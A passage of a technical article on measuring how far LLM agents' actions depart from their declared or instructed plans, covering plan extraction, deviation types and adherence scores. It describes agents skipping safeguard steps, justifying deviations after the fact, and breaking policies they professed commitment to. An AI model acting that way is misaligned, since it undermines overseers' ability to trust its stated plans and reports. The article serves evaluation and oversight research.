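# Measuring how far an LLM agent's actions depart from its plan

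## Plans, traces and deviations

Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions carry out its plan. The agents here are large language models (LLMs) that use tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. Many start from a plan, an ordered list of steps towards a goal, which is either supplied by a developer or user or written by the model. Most systems don't force the agent to follow the plan. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how far agents depart from their plans, and most of the direct evidence comes from a handful of studies published since late 2025.

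### The agent loop and its record

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. The model receives a text containing its instructions, the task, its earlier messages and the results of its earlier actions. It generates some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software executes the action and adds the result, which researchers call the observation, to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of steps. This pattern is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

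A trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, actions and their results in one run. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example from SWE-agent, a programming agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. In nine steps, the agent opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, edited the file, wrote and ran a broader test, edited the file again to cover some corner cases, reran the test and submitted its patch.

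The traces in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) are bulkier. They come from a research system in which a manager agent hands sub-tasks to a search agent. Each recorded operation has its own ID number and the ID number of its parent operation. Both agents write plans, and the search agent revises its plan after an initial set of up to four tool calls, so a single trace can contain several plans at different levels, written at different times.

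A plan in the prompt can influence the model's next action, but no component of the loop compares that action with the plan before executing it, which is why Liu and colleagues call such plans advisory. They suspect that the plan's influence weakens as file contents and error messages accumulate in the prompt. To test this, they reinserted the plan every five steps. Compliance rose for one of their four models, DeepSeek-V3, and stayed about the same for the other three, so the length of the text can only partly explain why models depart from the plan.

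Habits learned in training also seem to shape what agents do. When the instructions put the patch before the reproduction test, the coding model Devstral-small kept writing the test first. With no plan in the prompt, most of its runs still followed the usual sequence of finding the bug, reproducing it, patching it and validating the patch. A high adherence score therefore doesn't show whether the plan influenced the agent's actions.

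Developers can also make a plan binding. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built agents with and without binding plans. In their Plan+ReAct condition, the model writes a plan and an ordinary loop receives it as context. In the other condition, a program dispatches the parts of the plan according to the planning method the model chose. The software therefore determines the order of execution, although the agent can still run out of steps before it finishes.

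### Instructed and declared plans

An instructed plan is one that a developer or user gives to the agent. SWE-agent's default prompt contains one with four phases (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), which is the same for every bug. A declared plan is one that the agent itself writes before or during a run. In one of the runs that Oota and colleagues reproduce from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent declared that it would go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it.

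Because an instructed plan is known in advance, an evaluator can prepare one set of checks for thousands of runs. Declared plans differ from run to run, may be vague, and may change during a run. When an agent explicitly revises its plan, Oota and colleagues judge its later actions against the revision, and Jia and colleagues count replanned steps as part of the plan. The active plan is the latest explicit revision.

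An agent that departs from an instructed plan has failed to follow an instruction, whereas one that departs from its declared plan has predicted its own behaviour poorly. The poor prediction matters most when a person approved the run based on that plan.

### Adherence, quality, efficiency and success

An agent can depart from its plan and still perform well, and the studies distinguish four properties. Plan adherence is only whether the actions carry out the plan. Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal, and an evaluator judges it without looking at the execution. Efficiency is how directly the actions lead to the goal, without repeats or detours. Task success is whether the agent reached the goal.

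In some SWE-agent runs, the model faithfully followed a bad plan. The default plan asks for a test that reproduces the bug, which is sensible in general but hard to do for some bugs. Liu and colleagues inspected cases in which a model had failed with this plan but succeeded without one. The model had written a reproduction test as planned, but the test was wrong, and the model then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

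There were 96 such cases in total across the four models, but only 31 held up when the researchers repeated the runs to allow for chance. They also warn that a model may have succeeded without the plan because it had seen the fix in training.

GPT-5 mini, by contrast, reached a good result by ignoring the plan. On easier bugs, where the bug report probably says enough to locate the fault, it often went straight from reading the code to patching it. It followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. An experienced programmer might work similarly, but skipping a phase lowers the adherence score every time.

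An agent can follow its plan and still be inefficient. One ALFWorld agent planned six steps for putting two pillows on a sofa. It placed them one after the other, as planned, but took twelve actions, including an inventory check and two separate commands to put down the same pillow.

A plan's quality only weakly predicts whether the agent will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a second language model rate plans from 0 to 3. In ALFWorld, the step-by-step plans of the model DeepSeek-V4 averaged 2.84, and the agent succeeded on 64% of tasks. With a method that tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run, the average rating fell to 2.53 but success rose to 91%. Some of that rise may come from the extra attempts, but the correlation between rated quality and success across individual tasks also never exceeded 0.181.

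### Kinds of deviation

A deviation is a plan step that the agent omits, replaces or does out of order, or an action that is not in the plan. Two other cases belong with these because they look the same in a trace.

- Omission. The agent leaves out a step and carries on. One SWE-agent run went from three steps of reading code directly to an edit and then submitted the result, with no reproduction test and no validation. The patch did not fix the bug.
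- Substitution. The agent does something else in place of the step. In a trace that Jia and colleagues use as an example, the plan called for checking a statistic about women in computer science with the search tool. The agent wrote that it recalled the figure, and answered from memory.
- Reordering. All the steps occur, but in a different sequence. Another SWE-agent run spent its first four steps trying to reproduce a bug and only then looked through the code. It had to rewrite its test script repeatedly, and it too failed.
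- Addition. The agent does something that the plan does not mention. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran a project's existing tests as well as the new ones that the plan asked for, which is good practice. Researchers disagree on whether to count this at all: Liu and colleagues lower the score for any kind of activity outside the plan, while Oota and colleagues ignore extra actions unless they replace or block a planned step.
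- Unfinished execution. The agent starts on the plan and never gets to the end. One ALFWorld agent meant to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. The listed actions stop at the twentieth, with the agent still examining the tomato.
- Unannounced replanning. The agent changes course without writing a revised plan. Had it written one, the later actions might match the new plan perfectly. Since it did not, the evaluator has only the old plan to compare them with, and a sensible adjustment looks the same as a lapse.

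An agent can leave a plan unfinished without choosing to depart from it. In tests by Oota and colleagues, software dispatched the steps of large ALFWorld plans, which averaged ten to thirteen steps. Agents completed roughly 79 to 85% of the steps but finished the whole plan in only 30 to 41% of tasks. Each run was capped at 24 actions, so a low completion rate reflects the plan's size as much as the agent's fidelity to it.

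The kinds of deviation can be hard to separate. A substitution is an omission and an addition that an evaluator has paired after judging that the new action was meant to serve the same purpose as the omitted one.

### A refund as a running example

An example is an agent that handles refunds for a shop. At the start of a run, it declares a five-step plan: verify the customer (V), look up the order (L), read the refund policy (P), check whether the order is eligible (C) and issue the refund (R). Its trace contains five actions, one of which is an internal note (N) that is not in the plan.

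| Position | Plan | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V, verify the customer | V, verify the customer |
| 2 | L, look up the order | P, read the policy |
| 3 | P, read the policy | L, look up the order |
| 4 | C, check eligibility | N, write an internal note |
| 5 | R, issue the refund | R, issue the refund |

The agent swapped two steps, skipped the eligibility check and added a note. It never wrote a revised plan, so the original five steps remain the active plan. The note appears where the check should have been, but writing a note does not establish whether an order qualifies, so the natural reading is an omission plus an addition rather than a substitution. Reading the policy before looking up the order probably changes nothing, but the skipped check was the only step that could have stopped the refund.

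### What outcome scores miss

If the customer was entitled to the money, an outcome score, which depends only on the final state, records a success, just as it would if the agent had checked. But the next customer may not be entitled, and an agent that skips the check will still pay. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that a result that looks correct can hide unsafe or invalid actions taken to reach it.

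An agent can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the plan. Oota and colleagues mention memorization and chance. Liu and colleagues worry especially about memorization, because the models they tested may have been trained on public collections of GitHub bugs and their fixes. In their runs with the default plan, only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, followed the plan significantly more closely on the bugs they fixed than on the bugs they did not. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly less closely on the bugs it fixed, though the difference could easily be due to chance. We therefore can't infer from these models' success rates how closely they followed the plan.

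Failures are just as hard to diagnose from the outcome alone. If the shop refunds an order that did not qualify, the plan may have lacked an eligibility check, or the agent may have skipped one that was there. A developer would rewrite the plan in the first case, and in the second would remind the agent of the plan or build the check into the software. Liu and colleagues advise using compliance as a signal about the process, but they warn against maximizing it because agents sometimes do well to adapt.

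To get that signal, researchers compare the trace with the plan. Some use fixed rules and formulas, while others use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label another system's output or trace. Either way, the score needs to be reliable and valid. It is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent measurements of the same trace agree. It is valid to the extent that it measures deviation from the plan and not something else, such as whether the customer deserved the refund.

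## Establishing what the agent intended to do

To compare a trace with a plan, an evaluator first has to find the plan. That is easy with an instructed plan, but a declared plan is mixed with guesses, asides and rejected options in the agent's output. If the evaluator picks out the wrong sentences, the score will measure departures from a plan the agent never made.

### Finding the plan in the trace

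Jia and colleagues include a search procedure in the prompt for the judge that rates plan quality, and Oota and colleagues use much the same one. The version below splits its middle step in two.

1. Look for a section labelled as a plan. The first one is the initial plan, and any later one is a revision.
2. If no section has that label, look for a to-do list or a passage in which the agent sets out its next steps.
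3. Failing that, infer the plan from the agent's reasoning.
4. If the reasoning contains no plan either, report that none exists.

Evidence of a plan is weaker in loose reasoning than in a labelled plan or a checklist. A label or a checklist marks the text as steps to carry out. In loose reasoning, the evaluator has to tell "I will read the policy" from "I could read the policy", and the agent may write both. DeepEval's *Plan Adherence*, the documentation for a ready-made metric in a toolkit for testing LLM applications, describes a looser method, in which an LLM extracts the plan from the agent's thinking or reasoning and statements that only imply a plan count.

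Both research teams forbid the judge to fill gaps in the plan from what the agent went on to do. This keeps hindsight out of ratings of plan quality. It matters even more for ratings of adherence, because a judge that reconstructs the plan from the actions will find that the actions match it.

Next, the evaluator divides the plan into steps it can check against the trace. Oota and colleagues instruct their adherence judge to ignore explanation and motivation and, when a plan has sub-goals, to count only the lowest-level steps. For example, one ALFWorld plan had two sub-goals, acquiring a pepper shaker and placing it in a drawer. Under this instruction, the plan has five steps: go to the countertop, take the shaker, go to the drawer, open it, and put the shaker in.

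The score can depend on how the evaluator divides the plan into steps. Suppose the refund agent had written no numbered plan, only this: "The customer sounds upset, so I'll be quick. I'll verify them, find the order, check it against the policy and send the refund." The remark about the customer isn't a step. "Check it against the policy" could be one step or two. An evaluator who counts it as one might accept that the agent read the policy and find that it completed all four steps. An evaluator who counts reading the policy and applying it to the order as separate steps will find that the agent completed four out of five, because it skipped applying the policy, which is the step that protects the shop.

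### Runs without a plan

Sometimes no plan can be found in the trace. DeepEval gives such a run a passing score of 1, on the grounds that the agent had no plan to follow. Jia and colleagues dropped the adherence judge for two of their three sets of traces. One set came from a programming agent that did not write high-level planning steps into its trace, and the other from a commercial data-analysis agent whose planning steps were not recorded in the trace at the time of the study. They scored both agents on other properties, such as efficiency. Oota and colleagues built a rule-based checker that excludes individual runs in which it finds no step to score, and they report those runs separately.

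These choices can produce very different averages. Take 100 runs, of which 40 have no plan and the other 60 average 0.5.

| Treatment of the 40 runs | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Score them 1 | (40 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 | 0.70 |
| Leave them out | (60 × 0.5) / 60 | 0.50 |
| Score them 0 | (40 × 0 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 | 0.30 |

More generally, if a share *m* of the runs has no plan and the rest average *s*, scoring the missing plans as 1 gives an average of *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. This exceeds *s* by *m*(1 − *s*), so it inflates the scores of agents that follow their plans badly the most. An agent that writes a plan every time and averages 0.65 would rank below the agent in the table, which averages 0.5 on the runs where it has a plan.

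The average can also rise without any change in what the agent does. If a software update hid the agent's reasoning in 80 of the 100 runs, and the remaining 20 still averaged 0.5, the average would rise to 0.90. DeepEval's FAQ attributes an unexpected perfect score to a trace that doesn't contain the reasoning. This warning helps someone reading individual results, but not someone who sees only the average or the share of runs above the default pass mark of 0.5, because neither figure shows which runs are missing their reasoning.

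Giving runs without a plan a score of 0 is no better justified, unless the developer required a plan. In that case the agent has failed to follow an instruction, which should be counted separately. Leaving these runs out is the most defensible choice, but if an agent writes plans mainly for hard tasks, the average of 0.50 will mainly reflect its work on those tasks. The average should therefore be reported with its coverage, as 0.50 from the 60% of runs that contained a plan.

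The evaluator should also establish why a plan is missing. The data-analysis agent may well have made a plan that better logging would have captured, but an agent that simply reacts to each result has no plan to log.

### When the agent revises its plan

Agents that do write plans often rewrite them. Under the active-plan rule, an agent doesn't lose marks for skipping steps it has openly withdrawn.

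In the refund example, the agent might have written this after looking up the order: "The policy waives the eligibility check for orders under £10, and this one cost £8. I'll note that and issue the refund." The active plan then has two steps left, the note and the refund, and the agent carries out both, so the skipped check no longer counts as an omission, nor the note as an addition.

But the agent could also have written, "The customer is waiting, so I'll skip the eligibility check, leave a note and issue the refund." It would then take the same two actions, and the active-plan rule alone would give the same score. Oota and colleagues protect only "valid" revisions and let the judge decide which ones qualify.

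Jia and colleagues offer a more explicit test, although they place it under plan quality. Their judge examines the tool results and error messages just before a revision to identify what triggered it and why the original plan was no longer sufficient. It then assesses whether the new plan is a logical, necessary and efficient response to that trigger. In one revision that failed, the agent had not managed to carry out its first two steps, and its "updated" plan was identical to the old one.

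The £10 waiver passes this test if the policy in the trace contains it, which the evaluator can check. The customer's waiting fails as a reason because it doesn't affect whether the order qualifies. But the test is part of the plan quality score, so the second agent would still get full marks for adherence. An evaluator who lets revisions reset the plan therefore needs to read the two scores together.

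The timing of a revision also matters. A revision written before the changed action at least lets an observer know what to expect. If an agent skips a planned check, issues a refund, and only then writes that the check was unnecessary, it has explained a deviation from a plan that was still active. A revision written before the action isn't necessarily justified, since an agent can write an excuse just before it acts. If a person approved the original plan, that approval doesn't cover the agent's revision, so the evaluator has reason to score the run against the approved plan too.

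A study by Oota and colleagues suggests that replanning can greatly increase the share of planned steps an agent completes. It compared agents that followed a fixed plan with agents whose software could rewrite the remaining steps after each one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub bugs, DeepSeek-V4 completed 30% of its planned steps with the fixed plan and 100% with replanning, while the share of bugs it fixed rose from 37% to 40%. In ALFWorld, step completion rose from 87% to 100%. Replanning probably accounts for much of the increase in step completion, since a step that the planner has withdrawn no longer counts as unfinished. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the replanning agent still completed only 80% of its steps.

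Keeping only the last plan distorts the result more. In the refund example, the last plan has two steps, a note and a refund. The agent did everything in that plan, but verifying the customer, reading the policy and looking up the order now count as three unplanned actions. The record also no longer shows that the agent had planned an eligibility check. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping every version of the plan with its position in the trace. It can then report that the agent revised its plan once, and completed four of the five original steps and all the steps of its active plan.

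In a system with several agents, each has its own active plan. When a search agent rewrites its plan for one sub-task, the manager's plan remains active. Jia and colleagues therefore have their quality judge look for a separate sequence of plans from the manager and from each search agent.

### Whether agents do what they conclude

Extraction and the revision rule give the evaluator a written plan, but that plan may not determine what the agent does. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) asks separately whether an agent's stated conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from that conclusion.

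The setting is Texas Hold'em poker, which allows a simple benchmark for every decision. A player's equity is the estimated chance of winning the pot. The pot odds are the cost of a call divided by the size of the pot after that call. The benchmark is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. A simulation of 500 random deals estimates the true equity for each decision.

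Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands of poker, with four copies of the same model at the table, given different prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line with a tagged decision, and finally the action in a format the software could execute.

Wang compared two ways of finding the conclusion. One was a program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the tag.

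| Model | Inconsistent, phrase search | Responses readable | Inconsistent, tag | Responses readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The models seem to contradict themselves about a quarter of the time with the phrase search, but almost never with the tag. The search fails on sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger", which mention an action only to reject it.

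The two methods did not cover the same responses, but that can't explain the difference. Even if Haiku had been consistent in every response that the phrase search could not cover, the search would still have flagged about 13% of all of Haiku's responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase search had almost nothing to search.

Plan extraction has the same weakness. If the refund agent writes "I could offer store credit, but a refund is simpler", a careless extractor adds store credit to the plan and then reports that the agent left it out. The further down the search order an evaluator goes, the more of the measured deviation may come from extraction errors. An LLM should handle such sentences better than a phrase search, but Wang did not test one as an extractor.

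In the poker test, the tagged decision comes just before the action, so the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. A step in an agent's plan may lie dozens of actions back, behind error messages and unexpected results, so the low figures don't mean that agents follow their plans 99% of the time.

### From reasoning to conclusion

The larger gap opened earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. To find it, Wang had Haiku write its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines. Over 150 hands, this produced 1,928 readable decisions, and 62.1% of them matched the benchmark. Of the mismatches, 653 had all four lines in readable form:

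- In 37.8%, the model's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them.
- The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases, where small differences could tip the decision.

In one logged decision, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated its rule to raise with any equity above 0.217, then called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 218 decisions that broke the model's own rule, 99.5% were too cautious in this way, whereas arithmetic mistakes would have gone in both directions.

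When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualitative caveats, such errors fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Nearly all the remaining errors were still decisions that were too cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner made such errors in only 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the main diagnostic run, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

Putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably help. Flash-Lite matched the benchmark in 49.3% of decisions when given the rule, its lowest rate under any prompt, and Haiku did worse with the rule than when asked to think step by step.

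Wang points out that checking the model's decision against its own stated rule doesn't depend on the benchmark being right. That is true of the cases where the model broke its rule, but the breakdown as a whole does depend on the benchmark, since it included only decisions that missed the benchmark, and the simulation determined which equity estimates counted as wrong. The rule is also crude poker, requiring a raise in many spots where a good player might call, so some of Haiku's lapses may have been sensible play. They were still departures from what it had written, much as GPT-5 mini sometimes did well to skip a phase of its instructed plan. The labelled format may also have changed the model's behaviour, as Wang acknowledges.

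A plan-adherence score can miss this gap. Suppose the refund agent does carry out its eligibility check. It notes that the policy allows refunds within 30 days and that the order is 45 days old, concludes that the customer has been loyal and deserves an exception, and pays. Every planned step is in the trace and the payment follows from the conclusion, but the agent went wrong within the eligibility check when it reached that conclusion.

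### Commitments that never vary

A declaration can help predict behaviour only if it differs between runs that go well and runs that go badly. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its role description, memories and rules. They found a kind of declaration that did not differ between good and bad runs.

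Each test had three turns. The agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. It then faced a multiple-choice scenario from one of 12 regulated domains, and finally an objection to its choice. GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 5,760 runs in total. GPT-OSS-120B rated the opening commitment from 1 to 5 and checked the final choice against an answer key.

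Every run, for every model, received a commitment rating of 4 or 5. With the standard role description and memories, GLM still broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Kang and colleagues count a gap between what an agent says and what it does whenever an agent rated at least 4 breaks the policy. Since every run met that threshold, the gap rate equals the violation rate, and meeting the threshold could not help predict which runs would end in a violation.

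The finer ratings vary a little, with average commitment scores of 4.90 for GLM, 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.98 for Gemma. The models rank in the same order on compliance, but three models are too few to draw a conclusion from this.

The written role description and memories, which stressed following rules and resisting pressure, raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to that of the other two models. Yet expressed commitment was strong in all three models, with or without the description and memories.

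This evidence concerns promises to obey a policy rather than plans. The opening question was general, and Kang and colleagues note that a question about the specific scenario might have drawn more varied answers. A step-by-step plan is already more specific. For example, one refund agent's plan may include an eligibility check and another's may not, and the evaluator can look for the check in both traces. "I will follow company policy" contains no step to look for, so an extractor should not count it as a planned step.

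### How well written reasoning reflects the choice

Even a specific plan might not reflect what produced the model's actions. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer or action. Wang recalls a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which misleading cues in the prompt influenced models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. That experiment tested models that are now several generations old, and it examined answers to questions rather than actions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on actions.

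In one experiment, the open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each turn, the model received the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

To find when the model settled on a move, the researchers cut its reasoning off at many points and forced an immediate answer. Across 1,276 decisions, the probability of the model's eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to a move in writing. The preference had settled before that point in all but about one case, typically 523 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word).

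The sentence that announces a decision usually comes well after the model has started to favour it. Other experiments in the same study suggest that the reasoning still influences the decision. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. It gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt.

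Adding a single sentence to the text could change the model's move. The researchers added a line asserting that the model's second choice was correct, and looked at the cases where the model would eventually have made a different move. The model always switched if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The text can therefore still strongly influence the action after the model has settled on a preference. By contrast, small targeted edits to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) rarely produced the move they were meant to produce.

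The gap in the study's title is a measure of how badly an action fits what the model appears to know. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the maze from the model's activations, and estimated from its past moves how much it valued each state. For a move *a*, the gap is

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that the move leads to from state *s*, *g* is the estimated value of that state, and E averages over the states that the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that no other move had a higher expected value.

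The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning, even though the probes read the model's position less accurately by then. Reasoning thus seemed to make the model's moves fit the available information better without making that information clearer. The estimated values are a weak point because they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

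Three cases do not depend on such estimates. In each, the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but walked into the wall anyway. An agent can evidently have the relevant fact available and still act against it, though the researchers offer these cases as illustrations, not as a measured rate.

These results come from one fairly small model in one maze. The model received no record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't carry a plan from one turn to the next. The study therefore can't show how strongly a plan written at the start of a run shapes actions many turns later. It does suggest that a plan kept in the prompt can influence the agent's actions but won't fully explain why the agent took them.

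### What "intended" can mean

For measurement, the intended plan is the one that was active when the agent acted, whether the agent wrote it or received it. Two evaluators can check this in the trace without taking a view on whether language models have intentions in the human sense. Okcu and colleagues similarly describe "belief", "preference" and "commitment" as labels for what they measured, not as evidence of human-like cognition.

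Under this definition, an evaluator can use a score to report that the refund agent declared an eligibility check and did not carry one out. An evaluator would need different evidence to claim that the agent never meant to check, or that it wrote the plan to mislead the shop, because those are claims about causes.

One way to get such evidence is to change the plan and see whether the actions change with it, as Liu and colleagues did when they reordered an instructed plan. A developer could try the same with a declared plan by deleting or swapping a step before execution starts.

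Developers can also make the plan easier to find. Wang recommends asking for conclusions in a form that a program can check. Developers can do the same for plans by asking the agent to number its steps under a fixed label, write out every revision in full, and give the reason for each revision. The evaluator can then stop at the first stage of the search, without having to interpret loose reasoning.

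Asking for a plan may change how the agent behaves, however. When Oota and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4 write a plan before running its ordinary loop, its success rate went from 44% to 48% in ALFWorld and from 38% to 36% on SWE-bench Verified. Those changes are small, but an agent can succeed equally often while taking quite different actions. To learn how an agent behaves without a compulsory plan, a developer still has to run it without one, and some of those runs will have no adherence score.

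## Scoring steps completed and their order

Once the plan is a list of steps, an evaluator labels the agent's actions by the step they belong to. The evaluator can then compare the sequence of labelled actions with the plan using fairly simple arithmetic. Assigning the labels and choosing the formula require most of the judgement, and two reasonable formulas can give the same run very different scores.

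### From actions to plan steps

A plan step often takes several actions. A programming agent may open six files, search for a function name and list a directory, all to find one bug. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that labels each SWE-agent action with the phase it attempts:

- Navigation: the agent inspects files or directories.
- Reproduction: the agent writes or runs a new test before it has edited any of the application's code.
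- Patch: the agent edits the application's code.
- Validation: the agent writes or runs a new test after such an edit.

Tests that came with the project get a separate label, because running them is regression testing, which the default plan doesn't include. Actions such as checking the project's dependencies are labeled "General". If the agent writes and runs a Python script in a single command, the program parses the script and looks for assertions or imports of testing libraries to tell a test from a setup script.

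The labels agreed almost perfectly with those two researchers assigned by hand, but the rules can still mislabel steps because they ignore why the agent runs a test. The same command counts as reproduction before the first code edit and validation after it, so an agent that corrects a typo in the code and then writes its reproduction test appears to have skipped reproduction. The study's reordered plan, which puts the patch before the reproduction test, raises the same problem. Under the rule as stated, that test would count as validation, and even an agent that followed this plan would seem to have missed a phase.

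A label also shows only that the agent attempted a phase, so a reproduction test that tests the wrong thing gets the same label as a good one.

Labelling the refund agent's actions mostly means looking up which tool each one calls. The eligibility check could be an exception, because the agent might compare the order with the policy in its reasoning, which would leave no action to label. The scores below assume that the check is a tool call, so if it is missing from the trace, the agent skipped it.

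### Compliance, order and fidelity

Liu and colleagues compute three scores from the labels and combine them. Let *m* be the number of different steps in the plan, *c* the number of those steps that occur at least once in the trace, and *x* the number of kinds of action in the trace that the plan doesn't include.

- Plan phase compliance, PPC = *c* / *m*, is the share of the plan's steps that occur at all.
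- Plan order compliance, POC = *s* / *m*, is the share that occur in the right relative order. To find *s*, the evaluator goes through the plan in order, writes down the position in the trace where each step first occurs, and takes the length of the longest increasing subsequence. This is the longest list of rising numbers that remains after crossing out the ones that break the order.
- Plan phase fidelity, PPF = *m* / (*m* + *x*), falls as the trace contains more kinds of unplanned action.
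- Plan compliance, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), is the geometric mean of the three.

In the SWE-agent run that tried to reproduce its bug before looking through the code, navigation first occurred at step 5, reproduction at step 1, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest increasing subsequence of 5, 1, 8, 10 has three numbers (such as 1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. PPC is 1 because all four phases occurred.

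In the refund example, the plan is V, L, P, C, R (verify, look up, read the policy, check eligibility, refund) and the trace is V, P, L, N, R, where N is the unplanned note. V, L, P and R first occur at positions 1, 3, 2 and 5 of the trace, and C never occurs.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PPC | V, L, P and R occur, out of five steps | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| POC | The longest increasing subsequence of 1, 3, 2, 5 has three numbers | 3/5 = 0.60 |
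| PPF | Five planned kinds of action and one unplanned | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| PC | (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.83)^(1/3) | 0.74 |

### How each deviation changes the score

A skipped step lowers PC through both PPC and POC, because a step that never occurs can't occur in the right order. If the agent had skipped the eligibility check and otherwise kept to the plan, both PPC and POC would be 4/5 and PC would be 0.86. If it had only swapped the order of the lookup and policy steps, PC would be 0.93.

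Counting a skipped check twice may be fair, but it makes POC a poor measure of order. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, they reported average scores separately for the successful and failed runs of each of the four models. PPC and POC were identical to two decimal places in seven of these eight groups and differed by 0.01 in the eighth. To measure order alone, an evaluator can divide POC by PPC, which gives the share of completed steps that were in order. For the refund agent, this share is 3/4.

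The formulas imply that POC can never exceed PPC. The published averages break this limit in one case, DeepSeek-V3's successful runs under the plan without validation, where PPC is 0.72 and POC is 0.77. Either the table contains an error or the researchers' program does not follow the formula there.

Fidelity depends on how many kinds of extra action the agent takes, not on how often it takes each one. The refund agent's PPF is 5/6 whether it writes one internal note or fifty. A note, an email and a discount code would give 5/8, or 5/6 if the evaluator labelled all three "other". Fidelity also doesn't depend on how serious the action is, so emailing the customer's address to a stranger would lower PPF as much as writing the note.

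Some unplanned actions probably don't affect PPF. When the plan included running the project's existing tests, average PPF was 1.00 in all eight groups, which would be unlikely if every "General" action lowered the score.

Only the first occurrence of a step affects its place in the order. This suits debugging, where a good programmer patches, tests and patches again, but it suits payments less well, because an agent that follows the refund plan exactly and then issues the refund a second time still gets a perfect score on all three components. If the agent glances at the policy before doing anything else, then follows the whole plan, including a proper reading of the policy, its POC falls to 4/5 because the glance determines where the policy step falls in the order.

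POC also doesn't distinguish a harmless change of order from a dangerous one. Suppose the agent pays the refund first, then verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and checks eligibility. Only one step is out of place, so POC is 4/5 and PC is 0.93, the same scores it would get if it had only read the policy before looking up the order.

Liu and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a high score on one component can't make up for a low score on another. The choice hardly matters in the refund example, where the ordinary average is also 0.74. It matters more for an agent that verifies the customer and stops. With PPC and POC at 0.2 and PPF at 1, the ordinary average is 0.47 and the geometric mean is 0.34. Even 0.34 seems high for completing one step out of five, and it is partly due to the perfect fidelity score the agent gets because it did nothing unplanned.

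These formulas work best for a plan with a few distinct phases. The ALFWorld plan for putting two pillows on a sofa includes two trips to the same sofa, and a method that uses only first occurrences can't distinguish the second trip from the first.

### An all-or-nothing check

Declared plans often repeat steps in this way. Oota and colleagues wrote a program, the structure verifier, which compares such a plan with the trace and returns a single verdict on whether the agent kept to its structure. It works as follows:

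1. Remove any text in the plan that isn't a step to carry out, and set aside steps that have no corresponding action.
2. For each remaining step, find the actions that could fulfil it. The rules differ by benchmark and compare the intent of the step, such as taking something, and its target, such as a mug.
3. Look for a way to pair steps with actions so that both run in the same order.
4. Pass the run if every remaining step has a partner. Extra actions between the matched ones don't matter.

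For the third stage, the program uses dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. In the textbook version, *D*(*i*, *j*) is the largest number of in-order pairs between the first *i* steps and the first *j* actions. It is zero when *i* or *j* is zero, and otherwise it is the largest of

- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), which leaves step *i* without a partner;
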